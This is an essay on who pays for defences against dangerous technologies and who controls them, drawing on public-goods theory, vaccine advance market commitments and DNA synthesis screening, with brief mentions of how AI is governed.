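# Who controls powerful technologies, and which defences get built: the political economy of centralised and decentralised control

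## What the question is and the economics it rests on

Some technologies bring large benefits but can also do great harm. Machines that make DNA to order speed up vaccine research, but they could also help someone assemble a pathogen. Nuclear fission generates electricity and is also used in bombs that can destroy cities. Capable AI models can write software and help people break into it. Societies deal with such technologies by restricting who may use them, building defences, or both. Defences are tools or practices whose main effect is to prevent or limit harm, such as vaccines, software patches and checks on DNA orders.

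Two questions follow: who has a reason to pay for the defence, and who ends up controlling the technology. The answers affect each other. A cheap and reliable defence weakens the case for tight control. Without one, restricting the technology may be the only protection available, and whoever restricts it gains power over everyone else. Both questions have come up over pandemic vaccines, shared software, atomic energy and the American telephone monopoly, and they are now part of many arguments about AI.

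### What "centralised" can mean

Control over a technology is centralised when a few actors, public or private, decide who may develop or use it. It is decentralised when many independent actors can develop or use it and none can shut the others out. Developing a technology, using it and setting its rules are separate powers, and each can be held by a few actors or by many.

In AI, the power to develop the technology, the power to use it and the power to make its rules are distributed very differently. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, but at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also counted twelve companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their own models. Most such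 efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. So in early 2026 private firms held most of the power to develop AI and a good deal of the power to make its rules, while use was already widespread. A company that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, gives up control over its use but does not give anyone the means to train the next one.

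In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests another mix for biology. Instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine, he would have a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as a service. Researchers could still order what they need.

### Externalities and public goods

Suppose a defence costs 10 and is worth 1 to each of 100 people. Together they would gain 100 by spending 10, so they should buy it. But anyone who bought it alone would pay 10 for a benefit of 1. If they split the cost evenly, each would pay 0.10 and be 0.90 better off, but each could also keep the 0.10 and expect the other 99 to cover the cost. Economists call such a defence a public good because it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, which gives each person a reason to let others pay, or "free ride". In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023),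 the researcher Michael Nielsen observes that safety and security are often undersupplied public goods of this kind.

A tax can get round the problem, as can a pledge that binds only if enough others sign. A large stake also works. An insurer that bears the losses of eleven of the hundred people gains 11 by spending 10, so it will buy the defence without asking anybody. The other 89 people free-ride on its spending. A concentrated interest can therefore supply a defence that a dispersed public leaves unbuilt, which is one reason why the question of who pays often leads to the question of who controls.

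Public goods are one case of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A harmful externality can be far larger than the private gain that motivates it. Bostrom imagines an action, open to almost everybody, that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, this would help only in the narrow range of cases where the saving lies between the two figures.

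### How separate efforts add up to protection

In the example of the hundred people, one purchase protected everyone, but protection does not always work that way. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that theory had usually treated a public good as the sum of what individuals put in, and he studied two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Hal Varian, then an economist at Berkeley, illustrates all three rules with the walls of a city in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Under the sum rule, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the stone that the builders bring. Under the best-shot rule, the city has several walls, and only the highest matters. Under the weakest-link rule, the city has a single wall, and attackers come over its lowest stretch.

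Hirshleifer found that people undersupply protection much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. An owner who skimps on one stretch of the city wall weakens everyone's defence, including their own, so they cannot rely on their neighbours. Where a single success is enough for everybody, each person can wait and hope that somebody else achieves it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

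In Varian's model, each participant chooses an effort that costs *c* per unit and receives *v* if the system holds. Each extra unit of effort raises the chance that the system holds by less than the one before. A participant stops when another unit would add less than *c* to their own expected benefit, but the best outcome for society requires them to continue until another unit would add less than *c* to everyone's combined expected benefit.

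In an example with 100 identical people, *v* = 2 and *c* = 1, the chance that the defence holds is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the effort that counts. Under the sum rule, nobody wants to add effort once that chance reaches 50 per cent. If all 100 people's benefits are counted, effort should continue until the chance reaches 99.5 per cent. With more people, the best level would be even higher, but the actual level would still be 50 per cent.

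Under the weakest-link rule, the same hundred people can also settle at a 50 per cent chance that the wall holds. Under this rule, even perfect coordination could not improve on that, because all hundred must build to raise the wall. They can also get stuck at a lower chance, since nobody gains by building higher than their neighbours. But if one person differs from the rest, with a cost of 1.9 instead of 1, the chance drops to 5 per cent for everyone, while the social optimum barely moves from 50.

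These differences affect who should act. When efforts sum, the cheapest provider should do the work and everybody who benefits should share the bill. Varian shows that participants left to themselves leave the job to whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, who may not be the cheapest provider. For a best-shot defence, money should go to the one or few most capable actors, because spreading it evenly wastes most of it. With a weakest link, the others should help the weakest actor or require everybody to meet a common standard. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about the law. Fining the party that can prevent failure most cheaply gives the right incentive when efforts sum, but a weakest-link system needs a standard of due care, with liability for those who fall below it.

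### Why innovation follows the paying customer

So far the defence already existed, and the only dispute was over who should pay for it. Many defences have to be invented first, and inventors also choose what to work on. The theory of directed technical change, which the economist Daron Acemoglu has developed since the late 1990s, explains that choice by expected profit. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) separates two forces. The price effect draws innovation towards scarce inputs, because they are more expensive. The market size effect draws it towards abundant inputs, because an invention that works with them will find more users. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily producers can substitute one input for the other.

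Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023), a lecture that surveys it, describes Amy Finkelstein's work on three American policy changes that made certain vaccines more profitable: a 1986 reform that shielded makers of childhood vaccines from lawsuits, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and full Medicare payment for flu shots from 1993. Clinical trials for those vaccines became about two and a half times as likely.

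How strongly innovation responds to market size in general is less settled. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population to estimate that a 1 per cent larger potential market brings 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* finds a far smaller effect, with a 10 per cent larger market bringing 2.5 per cent more treatments. A research summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Supply is elastic, installment #6437* (2025), reports that each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra market size. In all three, innovation increases with market size.

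Profit, however, depends only on what customers pay. If a defence mostly benefits people who will never buy it, its market is small however much it is worth, and the defence lags behind. The nearest thing to a measurement of this gap comes from comparing prevention and cure in health care. Acemoglu compared 71 new medical technologies and found that a dollar spent on the preventive ones bought about 60 per cent more healthy life than a dollar spent on the curative ones. Yet he estimated that the firms behind cures charged markups of 170 per cent over cost, against 46 per cent for the firms behind preventive technologies. From the markups alone, he calculated that the ratio of curative to preventive technology in a well-directed system would be less than half of what the market produces, and he put the loss from this imbalance at 5 or 6 per cent of health care consumption. He urges ample caution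 about these figures because both the markups and the social benefits are hard to measure.

Patent law has the same effect. Much of a patent's fixed term can pass before a trial shows that a preventive drug works, because the trial has to wait to see who falls ill. Acemoglu cites Budish, Roin and Williams, who found that this favours late-stage cancer treatments over early treatment and prevention. Poverty has a similar effect, because medical research follows the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones.

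### The balance of attack and defence, and the order of inventions

How much harm a lagging defence allows depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of causing a given harm relative to the cost of preventing it. Varian's paper also includes a small model of this, in which a defender and an attacker each put in effort and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. How much each side puts in depends on its cost of effort relative to its stake, which is what the defender could lose or the attacker could win. If this ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to keep it from trying again. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to spend everything available and the attacker keeps attacking.

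Bostrom imagines an extreme case of such a reversal. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of fissile material, which is difficult to produce, and no non-state actor is known to have had one. Nobody knew in advance that the physics would make them this hard to build. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, governments would have had nothing they could practically guard, and Bostrom expects that individuals would have destroyed many cities.

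If the balance depends on which inventions exist, the order in which they arrive matters. Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He notes that this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, because the delay between a weapon and its countermeasure can be long or short. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and others at Oxford turned the idea into a principle of the same name for research funders and regulators. They recommend bringing forward three kinds of technology: defensive technologies; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, such as low-emission energy, which do the same job at lower risk.

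Anyone applying the principle must be able to tell early enough which technologies will raise risk and which will lower it, and must have some way to change the timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), they renamed the approach and discussed halting some technologies as well as delaying them. Bostrom adds that where destruction keeps the advantage however far technology advances, good timing gains a few years but no lasting safety.

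### Four positions on who should hold control

*Strong central governance.* Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put one back. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy at any cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Deterrence fails against people who do not care about getting caught, and if one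 person in a million is like that, a weapon that anybody can make leaves thousands of attackers. He argues that very demanding public control would work in most cases, with near-total surveillance inside states and a global authority able to bind them. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because such a system takes years to build and a discovery can spread in days, waiting for proof may leave too little time to build it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He grants that the same powers could entrench a despot or give the world a single point of failure, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

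*Dispersed defence.* Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a different answer in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead it in a good direction. In the passages that Nielsen quotes, he objects to the many plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and trust it to behave well. He fears that surveillance and AI could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, subdue a whole country. His programme, defensive acceleration or d/acc, would instead speed up technologies that favour defence and work without a large central protector. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose terrain made invasion hard and trade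 easy. On this view, defence and freedom support each other because people who can easily protect themselves have less need for a ruler to protect them.

*Open markets.* Others see danger in any attempt to steer innovation. The British science writer Matt Ridley, whose case Acemoglu reports before giving his own, argues that innovation proceeds by many small cumulative steps and that governments hamper it when they try to influence its direction. Advocates of this view accept a role for the state in supporting basic research, but then want competition to decide which ideas deserve more money. An open market also spreads control, because nobody needs permission to enter it. Advocates can cite many officials who tried to pick winners and failed, and recent studies in which Chinese industrial policy did not raise firms' productivity and traditional American military research contracts grew less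 effective over time. They can also point out that firms respond readily when there is money to earn, and conclude that if a defence is missing, one should first look for whatever stops somebody from selling it. Another danger they see in central control is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate, often by keeping out rivals.

*Counterweights to private power.* Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson agree that markets are good at experimenting, but they deny that the direction of technology is neutral. They argue that those who dominate a field also spread their view of what it is for. In AI, they say, the influence of dominant companies and research ideas from the 1950s and 60s has directed too much effort to replacing workers and too little to making them more productive. Acemoglu adds that established firms sometimes innovate chiefly to keep rivals from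 gaining ground, and that the inequality some technologies bring can erode support for democracy. Writers in the anti-monopoly tradition make a stronger political criticism, that a company that owns something everybody depends on can dictate terms to customers and competitors and pressure legislators, and voters cannot remove it. They would use public power to disperse private power, through competition law, forced licensing of patents or the break-up of a dominant firm. Many would also support stronger unions and publicly funded research that is accountable to somebody other than shareholders.

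## Pandemic vaccines: paying in advance for a defence

In early 2021 several Covid-19 vaccines had passed their trials, but supplies were short. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated what the world gained from its capacity to make them. The baseline was capacity for 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs), half of it ready in January 2021 and half in April. The estimate assumes that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's figure for lost output, to allow for damage to health and schooling. On these assumptions the capacity was worth $17.4 trillion over two years, or more than $5,800 per course, while manufacturers were charging $6 to $40 per course. Counting only lost output halves the benefit but still leaves $2,900 per course.

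The first billion courses a year do far more good than the fourth, so an average can overstate the value of adding capacity. Castillo and colleagues therefore also valued an extra billion courses of annual capacity above the baseline. They put its value at $989 billion if the factories were ready by April and $576 billion if they were ready by July. Even the lower figure, $576 per course, is 14 times the highest price manufacturers received.

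The benefit would also have been $1.3 trillion higher if all 3 billion courses of capacity had been ready in January. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) restates this as the value of having capacity for 1.5 billion courses a year three months sooner. A manufacturer paid by the dose earns almost none of that, because it collects the same revenue whether it fills an order in one year or two, and the smaller factory that takes two years is cheaper.

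### Why the price stays so far below the value

Part of the gap is an externality. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others and can go back to work, but will pay only for their own protection. Covid-19 vaccines blocked transmission less well than health officials had hoped, so they protected others less than vaccines for some other diseases do. Prevention also sells less well than cure, as Acemoglu's markups suggested. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, makes the same point about vaccines.

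Political pressure also holds down vaccine prices. Many people find it repugnant to profit from a pandemic, so governments cannot easily pay what a vaccine is worth when it is worth most. This especially matters for spare capacity, because a factory needed only in a severe wave would have to recover its cost during that wave, when public pressure stops it from raising prices. The same applies to suppliers of glass vials and other inputs.

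The order of events also discourages investment. Before a vaccine exists, a government may sincerely intend to pay well for it. But once a firm has spent money on research and factories, it can't get that money back by refusing to sell, so it will accept any price above the cost of making the doses. A government that buys for a whole country can push the price down towards that cost. Firms expect this and invest less, or not at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of advance market commitments around it. For reasons like these, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, consider firms unlikely to build vaccine capacity at the scale and speed that society needs.

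### How an advance market commitment works

Funders can pay for innovation through push funding, such as research grants, which pays for the effort in advance, or through pull funding, which pays only for a result. An advance market commitment (AMC) is a form of pull funding in which a funder makes a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product at a set price if someone develops it to a stated standard.

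The funder specifies what the product must do, sets a price or subsidy and a maximum quantity, and signs a contract that binds it to pay any firm whose product qualifies. Firms decide whether to try. The funder pays nothing unless a firm succeeds and an independent body confirms that its product meets the standard. It then pays for each dose that it or the eligible countries buy. In return, the firm usually agrees to keep its price low once the subsidy has run out.

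Suppose that research on a vaccine costs $500 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. If a successful vaccine would bring in $1 billion of profit after production costs, the firm can expect $200 million on average and will not start. If success would bring in $3 billion, the firm can expect $600 million, and the project is worth trying. The firm breaks even at $2.5 billion. An advance market commitment (AMC) that raises the profit from $1 billion to $3 billion therefore makes the project worth trying, and the funder pays nothing if the research fails, which happens four times out of five.

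Pull funding is no cheaper on average than a grant. A grant of $300 million would also allow the firm to break even. So would an extra $1.5 billion on success, which the funder would pay one time in five, at an average cost of $300 million. The two differ in who has to judge the odds. If the firm's scientists know the real chance is one in fifty, they may still take the grant, but they will ignore the AMC, because a fiftieth of $3 billion is only $60 million. But an AMC requires the firm to find the $500 million itself, which a small laboratory may be unable to do.

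Competition weakens each firm's incentive. If two firms with the same odds try independently and share the $3 billion whenever both succeed, each can expect $540 million. With three firms, each can expect only $488 million, which is less than the research costs, so the third stays out. A funder who wants many attempts at once has to offer more or pay for some of the work in advance.

### The pneumococcal pilot

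Economists first had malaria in mind for an AMC. Christopher Snyder, an economist who worked on the design, explained in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that malaria was too hard scientifically for the first trial. Even an AMC that doubled the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent would have looked like a failure four times out of five. The organisers instead chose pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and versions covering the strains of poorer countries were in late trials.

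Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes its rules. Firms competed for ten-year contracts with a price cap of $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 30 million a year secured 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. The firm received the money as a subsidy on its first sales, which raised the price to $7 for about the first fifth of the doses. Each firm's share depended on its annual capacity because a plain subsidy per dose would have let a single supplier build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly.

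GSK and Pfizer signed in 2010. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and by 2018 nearly half of the children in those countries were getting it. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the scheme. For a rough comparison, they used the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. An assessment for Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, pointed out that much of the claimed value rests on back-of-envelope comparisons like this one.

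Gavi's own evaluators were cautious about how much to credit the AMC. The first outcomes study, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, reported coverage three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage, but attributed this partly to other programmes and an earlier World Health Organization recommendation. The final evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the AMC had sped up research on vaccines already in development. It found that the scheme had expanded supply but done little for price competition, and judged that demand might have been high anyway. Snyder himself thinks that the improved vaccine would probably have been developed without the AMC, because rich countries were a lucrative market for it. The pilot is therefore fairly good evidence that a promised market can get factories built and vaccines delivered, but it provides very little evidence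 about whether an AMC can get a new vaccine developed, which was the original idea.

The harshest criticism is in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country, got 5 per cent in 2020. Pfizer and GSK expanded only as far as their contracts required, and shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF argues that Gavi negotiated without knowing the firms' costs, and should have insisted that they disclose those costs and transfer technology to other producers.

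Kremer and colleagues reply that a funder should prefer to pay too much than risk paying too little, because the loss is much greater if no firm takes part. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent risk that the firms would refuse the lower price. They also concede that both firms kept selling when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less from the start.

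### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the United States wanted many vaccine candidates at once, and factories for them before anyone knew which would work. Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, combined push funding, which paid for development, with pull funding, which committed the government to buying doses. *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine* (Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the government gave Moderna $954 million and Johnson & Johnson $456 million for development. It also agreed to buy 300 million doses from Moderna at $16.47 each and 100 million from Johnson & Johnson at $10. Some firms took only the purchase commitment, including Pfizer, whose contract was for 300 million doses at $19.90 each.

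Pull funding alone would have worked badly here. Any single price high enough to attract firms with unpromising vaccine candidates would have overpaid those with promising ones. A price per dose also gives firms no reason to hurry, and a penalty for lateness close to the social cost of delay would bankrupt most of them. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, conclude that a buyer who wants speed should pay for factories directly and carry most of the risk of failure, while leaving the firm some stake in success.

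Their model can also help in choosing which candidates to back. In an illustration that Glennerster, Che and colleagues base on it, the four most promising of six Covid-19 candidates had a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Replacing one of the four with a less promising candidate that used messenger RNA (mRNA) raised the chance to 66 per cent, because vaccines built on the same technology tend to fail together.

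One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $26 billion a day, so the programme's $13 billion budget would have paid for itself by ending the pandemic twelve hours sooner. It is harder to say how much of the speed came from the purchase promises. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022), in *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*, point out that development grants, overlapping trials and quicker regulatory review all helped. They also distinguish an AMC, which is open to any firm that qualifies, from an advance purchase agreement with a named supplier. Warp Speed's contracts were advance purchase agreements by this definition.

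Those agreements also determined who got the vaccine first. By August 2020, before regulators had licensed any vaccine, some rich countries had ordered about five doses per inhabitant. Nine months after approval, vaccination rates in Africa were still below 8 per cent. Private firms made the vaccine, but for the first year a few governments largely decided where it went. Contracts that reserve existing capacity push other countries back in the queue. Part of the delay was avoidable, because governments could have signed more contracts that added capacity, which still serve the signer first but get vaccine to everyone else sooner.

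Glennerster, Snyder and Tan propose building enough of this capacity before the next pandemic to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. They estimate that this would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, with an expected gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic to begin. Countries could free-ride on one another, but the United States would gain an estimated $61 billion from a programme of its own. Like the insurer in the example of the hundred people, it has a large enough stake to act alone.

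### What a universal vaccine would be worth

The 2022 boosters reached Americans almost a year after the Omicron variant appeared. A universal Covid-19 vaccine, which would work against variants that do not yet exist, could be in use before the next wave. Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues estimated how much such a vaccine would be worth to the United States by simulating the pandemic's future course 100,000 times.

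They started from 1,918 American Covid-19 deaths a week, the average from April 2022 to October 2023, and assumed this rate would continue until the pandemic ended, after about five years on average. In their model, dangerous variants arrived at random, each with a wave of deaths shaped like that of Alpha, Delta or Omicron. A booster took 36 weeks on average from the discovery of its variant. The universal vaccine took two years on average, but work on it began at once. Both prevented 90 per cent of deaths among the people who took them, about half the population. They valued each death avoided at $13.5 million.

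The universal vaccine was worth $2.6 trillion more than boosters if new variants kept arriving at a steady rate of 1.6 per cent a week, and $1.5 trillion more if arrivals slowed, as the trend in the data suggested. A booster arrived before its wave had passed in fewer than 1 per cent of the runs.

These totals leave out lost output and every other country, but they also assume that the vaccine succeeds, and an AMC can only make success more likely. If it raised the chance from 20 to 60 per cent, it would be worth $600 billion on the lower estimate and just over $1 trillion on the higher. Glennerster and colleagues put the AMC's cost at $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion.

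The model's assumptions about deaths and uptake look generous. Nearly all of the $1.5 trillion comes from preventing the steady weekly deaths, so if those halved, the figure would roughly halve too. Only 17 per cent of eligible Americans had taken the newest booster when the study appeared, though it was then just months old. With half the deaths and a third of the uptake that the model assumed, the AMC would still be worth about $100 billion, many times its cost. Yet no market offers anything like that reward, and the firms best placed to develop the vaccine, Moderna and Pfizer, sell the boosters it would replace.

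### When the funder changes its mind

These arrangements depend on the funder keeping its commitments. In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August it cancelled 22 more mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that the technology carried more risks than benefits, and promised to support "safer, broader vaccine platforms" instead. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and blamed growing opposition to immunisation among American officials. It also reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine,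 but reversed the decision a week later.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave a different reason for the cuts. In BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines*, he says that he believes in the technology, but that companies which made over $50 billion from it "can fund their own research". That is a reasonable argument for a seasonal flu vaccine, which has paying customers, but a weaker one for a vaccine against a pandemic that may never come. A firm chooses its next project by what it expects that project to earn, whatever it earned from the last one. If governments treat success in one pandemic as a reason to withdraw support before the next, firms will also take that into account when deciding whether to invest.

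Private and charitable money has replaced only part of what was lost. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership, gave Moderna $54 million. Drew Weissman, a professor of vaccine research at the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark that companies' contributions were "very minor".

In June, Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine* that agency scientists saw shortcomings in the data. The FDA's advisory panel nevertheless backed the vaccine unanimously, according to headlines in BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*, which also report that a federal court blocked Kennedy's attempts to change national vaccine policy. The agency had approved the vaccine by mid-August, when Pecci (2026) warned in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that scepticism about mRNA could still limit its impact. Political risk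 therefore did not close the American market, but it did remove well over a billion dollars of public funding within a few months. Weak demand for boosters may also have contributed to Moderna's retreat from new trials.

Moderna lost its funding even though it had a contract, which is a problem for anyone designing an advance market commitment (AMC). A ten-year promise has to last through several governments, which is a reason to pay the money into a separate fund at the start or to spread it over several donors, as the pneumococcal pilot did. An AMC open to every technology would also have meant that officials didn't have to choose between mRNA and the alternatives.

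### Cleaner air has no obvious buyer

Governments already buy vaccines for whole populations, but cleaner indoor air has no such natural customer. Building owners could clean the air with far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 207 to 230 nanometres, which kills germs and can be shone directly into occupied rooms. Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, modelled lamps in restaurants, offices and waiting rooms. In a normal winter, the estimated benefits were 30 to 290 times the cost in Switzerland and 10 to 110 times in Germany. In a severe pandemic, they were thousands of times the cost. These are results from a model, and Matysik and colleagues want tests in real buildings.

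Even if the ratios are roughly right, a restaurant owner has little reason to buy the lamps, because the owner pays for them while the benefits go to the diners, the people they would have infected, their employers and their health insurers. Diners cannot tell where they caught a cold, so they are unlikely to choose a restaurant for its air. An employer has more reason to buy lamps, because its staff would take fewer sick days, but it still ignores the infections they would have carried home. No single party has a large enough stake to act for the rest. This problem applies fully to the screening of DNA orders but only partly to vaccines. An AMC could lower the price of lamps by guaranteeing sales, but someone would still have to install and run them. Building codes might do more, as they do for fire safety, but the owners would have to pay.

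### What the funder has to specify and test

An AMC works only if the funder can specify the result it wants without naming the method, and someone other than the seller can check that result. In response to the Zika epidemic of 2015–16, for example, the UN children's fund UNICEF used $10 million from the American aid agency to promise to buy rapid tests that met fixed standards for catching infections and avoiding false alarms, as measured by outside laboratories. Three tests from two manufacturers passed, and UNICEF committed to buy about 1.2 million over three years. The funder carries the risk that demand will not last, and Thornton and colleagues note that no major outbreak has since created a lasting need for the tests.

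A universal vaccine is harder to specify, because no trial can test it against variants that have yet to appear. Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues suggest paying in stages. The first payment would require the vaccine to come within about five percentage points of existing boosters against current strains, and FDA experts to judge that its biology should give broad protection. The second would depend on how well the vaccine performed against new variants over several years. Staging protects the funder, but the firm must wait longer for a reward that a later government might withhold.

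A product can also pass every laboratory test and still be unwanted, such as a vaccine that needs colder storage than rural clinics have. In the pneumococcal pilot, countries had to pay part of the price, and Kremer and colleagues regard such payments as an important check when the product is still far off. The funder has to keep these payments low, because a country that refuses to pay leaves its children unprotected. For far-UVC, a specification would have to cover how fast a lamp clears live germs from a furnished room, how much light reaches people's eyes and skin, and how much ozone the lamp produces.

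Other ways to pay for public goods, such as quadratic and retroactive funding, do not require the funder to specify the product in advance, but they also give a firm less to borrow against. When nobody can yet describe the product, as in basic research on how immunity lasts, the funder has to pay for the research itself and choose who does it.

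## DNA synthesis screening: when one unscreened seller is enough

A company that pays to screen its DNA orders may get nothing in return, because a dangerous customer it turns away can buy from a competitor that doesn't screen. Far-UVC lamps are different, because a restaurant owner who installs them at least gets cleaner air in that restaurant.

DNA synthesis companies make DNA and RNA to customers' specified sequences and ship it to laboratories working on vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. Some also sell benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Nearly all of this trade is harmless, but a few sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. By the mid-2000s, private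 groups had written screening software that companies could choose to use.

Sequence screening compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern". Customer screening checks who the buyer is, where they work and whether the order fits a plausible scientific purpose. Software clears most orders without delay. When it flags one, a trained person must review it, question the customer and decide whether to fill the order. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that the software is fairly cheap but this human review can cost much more.

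### What nine careful sellers achieve

Suppose ten companies sell DNA. Nine screen perfectly and the tenth doesn't screen. A malicious buyer who can try all ten will be refused at most nine times before succeeding. The nine have paid for screening without stopping anyone willing to keep trying. In this respect, screening is a weakest-link good, like a city wall that protects only as well as its lowest stretch.

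The nine companies that screen still stop some buyers. A buyer who picks one company at random and gives up after a refusal succeeds only one time in ten. Screening can also stop persistent buyers if companies report refusals to the police. Suppose a buyer doesn't know which company skips the checks and keeps trying until one sells, with a 20 per cent chance of being caught after each refusal. The buyer's chance of success then falls from 100 to about 45 per cent. If the tenth company also screened, that chance would fall to zero.

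Reporting is patchy in practice. Companies interviewed for RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) had contacts in Britain and the United States they could report suspicious orders to, but knew of none for the EU. They also did not know what happened after they reported an order.

Even if 80 per cent of companies screened, this would achieve very little against a buyer who knew which ones did not, so it also helps to keep buyers uncertain. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which companies might let an order through.

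### When a standard is enough and when it takes a mandate

DNA companies have their own reasons to fear a disaster. Industry representatives told Hovde and colleagues that even a near miss could devastate the whole industry if the public blamed it on synthetic DNA. Whether that fear is enough to make every company screen depends on what a company gains by skipping the checks.

Suppose screening costs each of the ten companies $1 million a year, and each faces an expected loss of $3 million a year from a possible disaster unless all ten screen. A company that sees the other nine screening will pay $1 million to avoid losing $3 million. If it sees that one of the nine does not screen, it won't screen either, because its own checks would no longer prevent the loss. The industry can therefore settle with every company screening or with none screening. This is a coordination problem because every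 company prefers that all of them screen. A common standard can get them there if each company can see that the others follow it.

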